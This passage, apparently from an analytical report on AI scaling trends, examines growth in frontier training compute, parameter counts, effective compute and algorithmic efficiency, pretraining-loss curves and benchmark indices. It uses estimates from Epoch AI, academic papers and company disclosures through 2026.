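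According to Sevilla's group, companies began spending far more on a few flagship systems around 2015, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo. These systems used about a hundred times as much compute as ordinary models of the time, and their compute then grew more slowly. Amodei and Hernandez had mixed both groups, and their data ended just after the jump, which made growth look very fast. Sevilla's group fitted one line to their own data for the same years and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the 2018 result.

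But the same numbers fit a single trend that slowed down after 2017. The researchers preferred the first reading, though they admitted that they had sorted the large-scale models by eye before choosing a statistical cut-off. They also warned against fitting lines to record-holders, because expensive one-off projects dominate them. In their own data, nine models set compute records from 2016 to 2022 if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are left out. Including the two Go systems reduces the count to seven, because several later models did not exceed their compute, and makes the trend slower.

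Epoch AI, which Sevilla now directs, updated the analysis in 2024 with 333 compute estimates for models since 2010, up from 98. The study by Sevilla and Edu Roldán replaced the old cut-off with the simpler top-ten definition of a frontier model. With the same data, the old definition would have given growth of 3.7 times a year and the new one gave 5.3. Their other results, from Epoch AI, vary at least as much:

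| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Top ten at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Top ten at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| The same, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 | 7.4 to 12.2 |
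| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| OpenAI's five flagship GPT models | 2018 to 2023 | 10.9 | 4.0 to 62.6 |

Language models grew so fast at first because they started small. The largest caught up with the frontier of the whole field around 2020, when GPT-3 appeared, and then grew about as fast as other frontier models. Extrapolating the earlier rate of 9.5 times a year would therefore have overestimated later growth. The number of models included in the top group made little difference, since any number from 5 to 20 gave growth of between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year since 2010.

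Sevilla and Roldán recommended summarizing recent growth in training compute as four to five times a year. They tested this range by projecting forward from GPT-3. At fourfold growth, the largest model would have used 10²⁵ FLOP at GPT-4's release and 4 × 10²⁵ at Gemini Ultra's. At fivefold growth, it would have used 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. The estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, lie between these projections. However, they made this check after the fact. Using only data from before GPT-3, they would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for all notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Over six years, projections at those two rates differ by a factor of a hundred.

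In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total along the trend for the top five models. Our World in Data gives a growth rate of 4.3 times a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010.

The largest single model has grown less than this. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, the record rose about 3,000-fold in a little over six years, or 3.5 times a year. Both rates can be right because GPT-3 was unusually large for 2020, well above the fitted line. But repeating Sevilla and Roldán's projection from GPT-3 to September 2026 gives 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at fourfold growth and 8 × 10²⁷ at fivefold, against an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ for Astra. The record has grown only about threefold a year since GPT-4. Either the frontier has slowed or a larger model is missing from the database. Fivefold annual growth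 describes the top group since 2020 fairly well, but it predicts the size of the next record poorly when extrapolated from GPT-3.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Training compute can grow because developers use more chips, because each chip is faster, or because they let the chips run for longer. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each for the top ten models since 2018:

| Component | Growth per year | Share of growth |
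|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 27% |

The shares come from the logarithms of the growth factors, since the factors multiply. Together the factors give growth of 3.6 times a year. This is somewhat below the 4.2 times a year that Epoch AI found for training compute directly, because many models lack a figure for at least one component. Utilization also rose by perhaps 10 per cent a year, but estimates of it were available for only 22 models.

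The number of chips and their speed can keep rising as long as companies build bigger data centres and manufacturers improve their chips. Epoch AI found that training time also grew, by a factor of about 1.4 a year for the top five language models since 2020, but it argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

The reason is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose a company wants to finish a model on a certain date and cannot change either during the run. Starting earlier gives it more time but ties it to older technology. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r per year, a run of L years achieves an amount of useful work proportional to

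L × e^(−rL)

which is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and that chips offer 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year. Then r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If methods improved sixfold a year, at the upper end of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall below six months.

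If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier training runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is not rigid, since companies can add new chips during a run, but runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

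Keeping up the old pace would take more chips, and chip supply limits how far that can go. In Epoch AI's breakdown, the number and speed of chips together grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown at about the same rate since 2024, by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from roughly six in 2023. If training runs stayed the same length, the largest run could grow faster than total supply only by taking an ever larger share of it.

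Training compute still has room to grow for the next few years. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run ever and used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the run used 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 per cent utilization, it would reach 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 109 days. That supports the order of magnitude of the Astra estimate, though OpenAI has published neither the length of the run nor the utilization. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At the same utilization, the whole site could perform about five times the Astra estimate in three months.

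### Parameter counts rise, then fall

For a while, parameter counts grew even faster than training compute. OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later, about 1,500 times as many. Epoch AI's founders noticed the acceleration in their 2021 survey of 139 systems. Model size had doubled about every 18 to 24 months in all fields until sometime between 2016 and 2018. For language models, the survey put the doubling time after that at four to eight months in one place and three to five in another, so the estimates were rough. Epoch AI also acknowledged a preference for papers that stated their parameter counts, "in particular larger models that were developed to test the limits", which makes growth look faster.

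If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion is right, the total parameter count rose another tenfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But GPT-4 is thought to be a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. If it has six to eight total parameters for each active one, it would use 225 to 300 billion per token, less than twice as many as GPT-3. Most of the apparent growth would then come from the change in design.

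After GPT-4, even the total number of parameters in leading models fell. Erdil calculated that if the earlier growth had continued, the leading models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. He estimated that GPT-4o had 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 400 billion. He based these estimates on prices and speeds, but open-weight models also got smaller. The two best at the time, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, had 123 billion and 70 billion parameters and did better on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

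Erdil gives four causes for the reversal. Demand rose steeply after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the cost of running a model began to matter more than the cost of training it. Developers responded by overtraining smaller models and by distilling large models into small ones. They also moved from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's, which recommends fewer parameters for the same compute.

His other two causes are reasoning models and synthetic data. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, perhaps ten tokens for each one the user sees, so the speed of small models became more valuable. Developers also began to train on synthetic data, and they can use a lot of compute to generate and select each token, which raises the compute behind a model without making it larger.

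The switch in scaling laws could happen only once, so although it probably explains part of the fall in model size, it can't keep models small. Demand and reasoning continue to favour smaller models, but better hardware offsets this by making a model of any given size cheaper to run. Erdil therefore expected sizes to recover. In December 2024 he gave an 80 per cent chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60 per cent chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in size in the three years after that.

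Nobody outside the companies can confirm whether the first forecast was right. OpenAI has never published GPT-5's size, and according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, it has not disclosed GPT-6 Astra's. Indirect evidence suggests that sizes recovered, but perhaps later than he expected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters, nearly matching the leaked figure for GPT-4, and Li's tests of factual recall suggest that several closed models are larger than any open one.

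The second forecast runs until about 2028 and seems to be holding so far. Nesov guessed that Claude Mythos 5 has 10 trillion parameters, which would be less than six times GPT-4's size. He made that guess before Anthropic's correction led him to lower several of his assumptions. Judging from open models, only total parameter counts seem to have recovered. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters on each token, less than a third as many as GPT-3.

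### A newer model with less compute

Training compute can also fall from one model to the next. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5, released that February, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had previously raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, and another hundredfold increase after GPT-4 would have put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

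Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute in post-training. Before September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much on pretraining as on post-training. New reinforcement learning methods for reasoning then made extra post-training so effective that a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result for $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold reduction in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it differs between benchmarks.

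OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got a still better model, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training a larger model requires longer and more expensive experiments, and rivals such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. This explanation is an inference, since OpenAI has not given its reasons. The article also counts only the compute used in the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5 did.

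Such a saving lasts only while post-training is a small part of the total. If reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, as Epoch AI reported, it would go from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to matching it in six to ten months. From then on, doubling post-training would also add substantially to total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's statement that Astra was its largest run confirms this without relying on an outside estimate. If Astra took 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it used about 47 times as much compute as GPT-4, two generations earlier.

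The largest model may not be the most capable. Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The compute of the largest models, meanwhile, grew fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals. A trend through the top five models by compute is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the most capable models used, and for 2023 to 2025 it overstates how fast that compute grew.

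### What missing and mistaken figures do to the slope

If every estimate were double the true value, the fitted line would be higher but have the same slope. Errors that vary randomly from model to model make the slope less certain. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for these by refitting their lines a thousand times, each time drawing a new sample of models and multiplying each estimate by its own random factor between a half and two. Only errors that change over time bias the slope, and there is reason to expect them because the early figures come mostly from developers and the recent ones mostly from outsiders.

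Errors in the models at either end of the period affect the growth rate most. In the example with eleven models, the "Likely" label allows for a tenfold error in the figure for GPT-6 Astra. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, top-three growth since 2020 would be 3.2 times a year, and if it were ten times the estimate, growth would be 5.2 times a year. The same error in a model from the middle of the period, such as GPT-4, would hardly change the slope.

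Ranking models by estimated compute also biases the top five toward overestimates, because a model is more likely to enter the group if its estimate is too high and to drop out if its estimate is too low. This bias hardly mattered in 2020, when most figures were public, but it has probably grown as developers have disclosed less, making the trend too steep.

Estimates from benchmark scores can also be too high. They are based on the assumption that every developer needs about the same compute to reach a given score, so a company with better methods will seem to have used more than it did. Kaplan says that estimates for Anthropic's models have usually been too high. Such errors affect the trend for all notable models more than the trend for the top five. The seven largest entries in the database come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, and a Claude model below 10²⁶ FLOP would not displace any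 recent record.

Other errors make the trend too flat. A fit leaves out large models that have no compute figure, and many of the newest leading models have none. If Anthropic's largest models took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Nesov thinks, they may belong in the top group. Estimates based on parameters and pretraining tokens can also miss post-training compute, which has grown as a share of the total.

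These biases partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much. The 90 per cent interval of four to six times a year for frontier language models does not capture this uncertainty, because it comes from refitting the line to samples of the same database, which cannot reveal an error that most of the recent entries share. The uncertainty is tolerable over long periods. Even if the recent figures were all ten times too high, compute at the frontier would still have grown about a thousandfold since 2020, instead of ten-thousandfold. But an error of that size is larger than a single year's growth, so the database cannot show whether the frontier sped up or slowed down in 2026.

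## Comparing compute across years when algorithms improve

A FLOP count doesn't measure how well a developer used the compute, so a model trained with less compute can be more capable. DeepSeek-V3 is more capable than the original GPT-4, though it took about a sixth of the training compute estimated for GPT-4. On an index that combines many benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 version scores 136.5 and the original GPT-4 scores 125.8, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. PaLM took about three quarters as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and scores only 114.6.

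Developers have learned to use compute more effectively by choosing and cleaning training text more carefully, improving the architecture and optimizer, dividing compute better between parameters and tokens, and getting more out of post-training. Researchers call the combined effect algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from data. As a result, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 produces a stronger model than a run of the same size did in 2023.

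### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts a FLOP count for the year's methods, much as economists adjust a price for inflation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, defined it by adding the date to the Chinchilla formula. They replaced N and D with

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year a model appeared and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants α′ and β′ are the rates at which better methods stretch parameters and data. (They are not the exponents α and β of the original formula.) A model from the reference year has N_eff = N and D_eff = D, and a later model of the same size behaves as if it were larger and had seen more text.

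Multiplying the two as in the usual rule, 6 × N_eff × D_eff, gives

C_eff = C × 2^((Y − Y₀)/T)

where T is the number of years in which better methods alone double effective compute. If T is 0.7 years, 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 is worth about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 2023 methods, because three years contain 4.3 doublings. A developer with only the methods of 2023 would have needed about twenty times as much compute for the same result.

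### Estimates of the rate

To estimate T, Ho's group collected the results of over 400 language models on three long-standing text datasets, two from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023, came with the parameter count, training set size and test loss that the formula needs. The group fitted about 90 versions of the formula and compared them by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others.

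In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Over three years the range widens to between 6-fold and 250-fold, so the 2 × 10²⁶ figure above could be about ten times higher or about three times lower.

The interval is wide partly because models grew while methods improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The papers also used different tokenizers and test procedures. The fit doesn't show whether gains came from better training text or from methods that help models learn more from the same text.

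Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. They were wary of this number because no pair of models in their data showed a gain anywhere near it. It is also sensitive to the doubling time. Lengthening that from 7.5 to 8.4 months reduces the nine-year gain to about 7,400-fold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho published with a different group in December 2025, estimated faster efficiency gains, of about sixfold a year, or a doubling every 4.6 months. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would match 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP used with 2023 methods. The sixfold estimate is just inside the 2024 paper's interval, so the two results do not contradict each other. But the 2024 paper measured the loss of pretrained models and deliberately left out post-training, while the later one used benchmark scores, which post-training raises.

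### Gains that grow with scale

Both estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the transformer, the most important innovation of the period.

They started with a small modern transformer and reversed its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the dominant language model design before 2017, to the transformer, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap, and combining the gains reported in individual papers exaggerates the total. Even with generous allowances for data,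 tokenizers and mixtures of experts, the researchers could account for only a 76-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 paper.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, from 1.6 million to about 29 million parameters, and subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5, which takes a larger run.

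This pattern arises whenever two methods follow power laws with different exponents. Suppose the removable loss falls as a × C^(−p) with the old method and as b × C^(−q) with the new one, where q is larger than p. The compute the old method needs to match a run of C FLOP with the new one, divided by C, is

gain = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

With p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, for example, the gain grows as C^0.25. It increases by a factor of 1.8 with every tenfold increase in compute, and by a factor of about 32 with a millionfold increase. If p and q are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach's group found roughly this for the changes made to transformers since 2017.

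The gain from moving from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all these effects to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, the better scaling law 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the progress came from the transformer and the better scaling law, whose benefits grow with compute.

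The reconstruction is still 6.5 times short of 22,000. The missing factor could come from data and tokenizers, or from an error in the measured exponents, which would matter a great deal because the largest model in the experiment had 29 million parameters. The LSTMs may also have done badly because nobody has spent years learning how to scale them. But the older estimate of 22,000 could equally be too high. Gundlach's group cites a 2025 analysis by Whitfill, who argued that correcting for the way compute and efficiency rose together would lower the estimate by about an order of magnitude, to around 2,000. That is somewhat below the reconstructed total.

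Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, covered part of what the MIT experiments left out. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public text dataset, then trained models on combinations of the recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss can't be used to compare models trained on different texts, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of 44, or a factor of 1.9 per year.

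This is far below sixfold, but the runs were very small by current standards, and the MIT results predict that new architectures help small runs least. Gundlach's group left gains from data out of the 3,360-fold reconstruction because the published estimates were too uncertain. A 12-fold gain from data could therefore more than account for the missing factor of 6.5, although the years and the scale of the runs differ.

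These results also mean that progress has been slower for researchers without large budgets, because the laboratories with the most compute gained the most from the same published ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to a decade of better hardware.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore also depends on the baseline method. Gundlach et al. considered a company that trains ever larger mixtures of experts without inventing anything. Its efficiency appears to improve by 63 per cent a year when its models are compared with LSTMs of equal compute, because their advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. If the baseline is a dense transformer, the company makes no progress, because the advantage stays at a factor of two.

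### The scale at which old and new methods meet

Companies face a version of this problem when they measure their own progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another, using better methods, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates from its scaling curve for the 2025 methods that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3.

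The company could instead run the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, as in 2025. The resulting model is weaker, and the 2025 methods could match it with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Now the gain is 2.5. The methods have not changed, only the scale of the comparison. Davidson's other example, the advantage of a mixture of experts over a dense model, has a wider gap between scales:

| Comparison (invented numbers) | Compute with the new method | Compute the old method needs | Gain |
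|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 methods against 2025 methods, at 2026 scale | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3 |
| 2026 methods against 2025 methods, at 2025 scale | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| Mixture of experts against dense, large run | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| Mixture of experts against dense, small run | 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 |

Yearly gains of 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold compound to roughly 400-fold and 100-fold progress over five years. Davidson suspects that the rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies come from calculations of the first kind. He cares about the second kind because he wants to know how fast AI could improve if compute stopped growing. The first kind is the right one for estimating how much compute a developer saved on an actual 2026 model. A published rate is hard to use if its source does not give the scale.

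### OpenAI's loss curve

All the experiments above used models much smaller than frontier systems. The frontier laboratories have better data, and two of them released some of it in late 2026.

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, as a common measure of progress for all developers. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It has since fallen below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Using the same conversion as before, the typical probability given to the correct next token was 37 per cent for GPT-3.5, 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 47 per cent for the model at 0.76. The losses are far below the 1.97 calculated for Chinchilla only because OpenAI tested its models on its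 own code, which is more predictable than ordinary text.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain report that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the loss would have taken almost seven years to fall from 0.91 to 0.76.

The earlier rate averages two quite different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly moved. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was little better by this measure, and that GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5. The sevenfold acceleration is therefore partly a recovery from an unusually long plateau at one company.

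The LessWrong user gw thinks this recovery explains the whole break (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, gw writes, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI could then apply the methods it had accumulated and use chips it had not been able to use well before. If so, the steep line reflects a backlog, and its slope should not continue once OpenAI has worked through it. The explanation is plausible and fits the dates, but it rests on public remarks and rumours, and gw offers it as the hypothesis to beat rather than as established.

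The measurement is also in doubt, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the text as well as before has a loss 5 per cent higher. That would raise GPT-4's loss from 0.91 to 0.96, which is more than two years of progress at the slower rate. An uncorrected switch would therefore make the plateau after GPT-4 look flatter than it was. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

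The test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. He also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov's results in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* somewhat weaken that objection. He measured open-weight models' loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and the choice of text made little difference. It is unknown whether the same holds for OpenAI's private code.

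The curve plots loss against date and gives no compute figures. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without compute figures, readers can't tell whether a fall in loss came from larger runs, better methods or both.

### Combining benchmarks into one score

Loss measures only the result of pretraining, so comparing finished models requires a measure of what they can do. A single benchmark is a poor measure across years because a test that is hard for a 2023 model may be trivial for a 2026 model, and one that is hard enough to separate 2026 models may give near-zero scores for all older ones.

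The Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page describes a single scale that combines many benchmarks so as to compare models over time. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and is similar to the way testing agencies compare pupils who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness k, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark is

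score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With k = 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty scores 73 per cent, and one twenty points above scores 88 per cent. A computer searches for the values of c, d and k that best fit all the known results together. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, no model has to take every test. GPT-4 and a 2026 model may share no useful benchmark, but they can be compared through models from the years between.

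The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score of 150 does not mean 15 per cent more capability than a score of 130. Scores of older models are also uncertain, since few of the current benchmarks suit them. The interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, which includes the scores of both GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the change as a way to get better-founded uncertainty estimates and to compare two models directly.

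Such an index makes it possible to compare the training compute of models from different dates with about the same score. Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, scores 127.7. Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, scores 126.9 with about a sixth of the compute. This difference may not reflect a true sixfold gain in efficiency within five months, because the intervals around the two scores are more than ten points wide. Also, if Meta used the larger model's output to train the smaller one, part of the saving depended on the earlier training run.

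### Equal loss, different ability

Anthropic's answer to OpenAI relied on comparisons of this kind. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to using it to limit AI development, partly because it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, he also argued that developers can change the number by how they set up training or format the test, and that a cap on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so their curves can be compared by slope but not by level.

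Kaplan's examples used Anthropic's own index. The company adapted Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. For these seven models, however, the two are close:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 (December 2024) | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
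| o3 (April 2025) | about 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024) | | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | | 140 | 141.6 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3 on Anthropic's index. Between GPT-4o and o3, loss barely changed while the score rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Loss still mattered, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, mostly without training for reasoning. Loss is a fair guide to how strong a pretrained model is, but a bad way to rank finished models with different post-training.

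Seven selected models cannot establish how much post-training contributes to the general trend. Ivanov tried to estimate this with 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its pretraining loss, corrected for tokenizer differences. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so 52 per cent of their progress (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent) would have happened without any improvement in loss.

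The other half came with lower loss, which reflects both larger pretraining runs and better pretraining methods. As Ivanov says, the figure may not apply to closed models. It would probably change if developers could no longer improve pretraining and put all their effort elsewhere, and it also depends on how long the newer models worked on each answer.

### Compute spent on answers

Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP to answer a question in 500 tokens. If it first writes 64,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 130 times as much.

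Benchmark scores also depend on test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer each question. Epoch AI's table lists many models with the setting used for each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 64,000 tokens for thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 had 32,000, and GPT-5 ran at "high" effort. GPT-4 and PaLM had no comparable setting. When a 2025 model beats a 2023 model with the same training compute, some of the advantage comes from better training and some from extra computation on each question. An estimate of algorithmic progress that divides benchmark scores by training compute alone attributes the whole advantage to better training.

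The timing suggests that the effect is large. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. A second measure, METR's estimate of how long a task AI agents can complete, began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that several changes arrived within the same few months: more compute at test time, more reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. One of the four measures it examined, WeirdML V2, did not accelerate. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that training has not focused on such conditions.

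Companies also sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist observed that the change in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. The simplest explanation, in nostalgebraist's view, is that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. A line through the best model of each date would then show two accelerations, even though each company sped up only once.

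Holding test-time compute fixed solves part of the problem. An evaluator can allow every model the same number of tokens or the same spending per question, or plot the score against the allowance. But another 64,000 tokens would help GPT-4 little, because nobody trained it to use them. Models benefit from a long chain of reasoning because of better training, so the gain comes partly from training and partly from test-time compute, and there is no single correct way to divide it. Pretraining loss avoids this difficulty. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that reasoning before an answer does not lower a model's perplexity.

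### Scale or algorithms

Epoch AI wrote in *Trends in AI* that scale is the main source of progress. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Both have good data, but their claims seem to contradict each other.

The most detailed published case for scale is still the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They estimated that physical compute grew a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, which in logarithmic terms is somewhat under two thirds of the growth in effective compute. They also used a method from game theory to attribute the fall in loss between pairs of models to its possible causes, averaging each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. Scale accounted for 81 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, and 93 per cent of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.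 For most pairs, it accounted for between 60 and 95 per cent.

The first of these calculations is easy to repeat for later years. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor h, the share of scale in the growth of effective compute is ln g / (ln g + ln h). Scale dominates when g is larger than h. The rates given so far lead to either conclusion:

| Growth of training compute | Efficiency 2.1 times a year (Gundlach and colleagues) | Efficiency 2.7 times a year (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | Efficiency 6 times a year (Ho and others, 2025) |
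|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year (frontier models since 2020) | 68% | 62% | 47% |
| 3 times a year (largest known run since GPT-4) | 60% | 53% | 38% |

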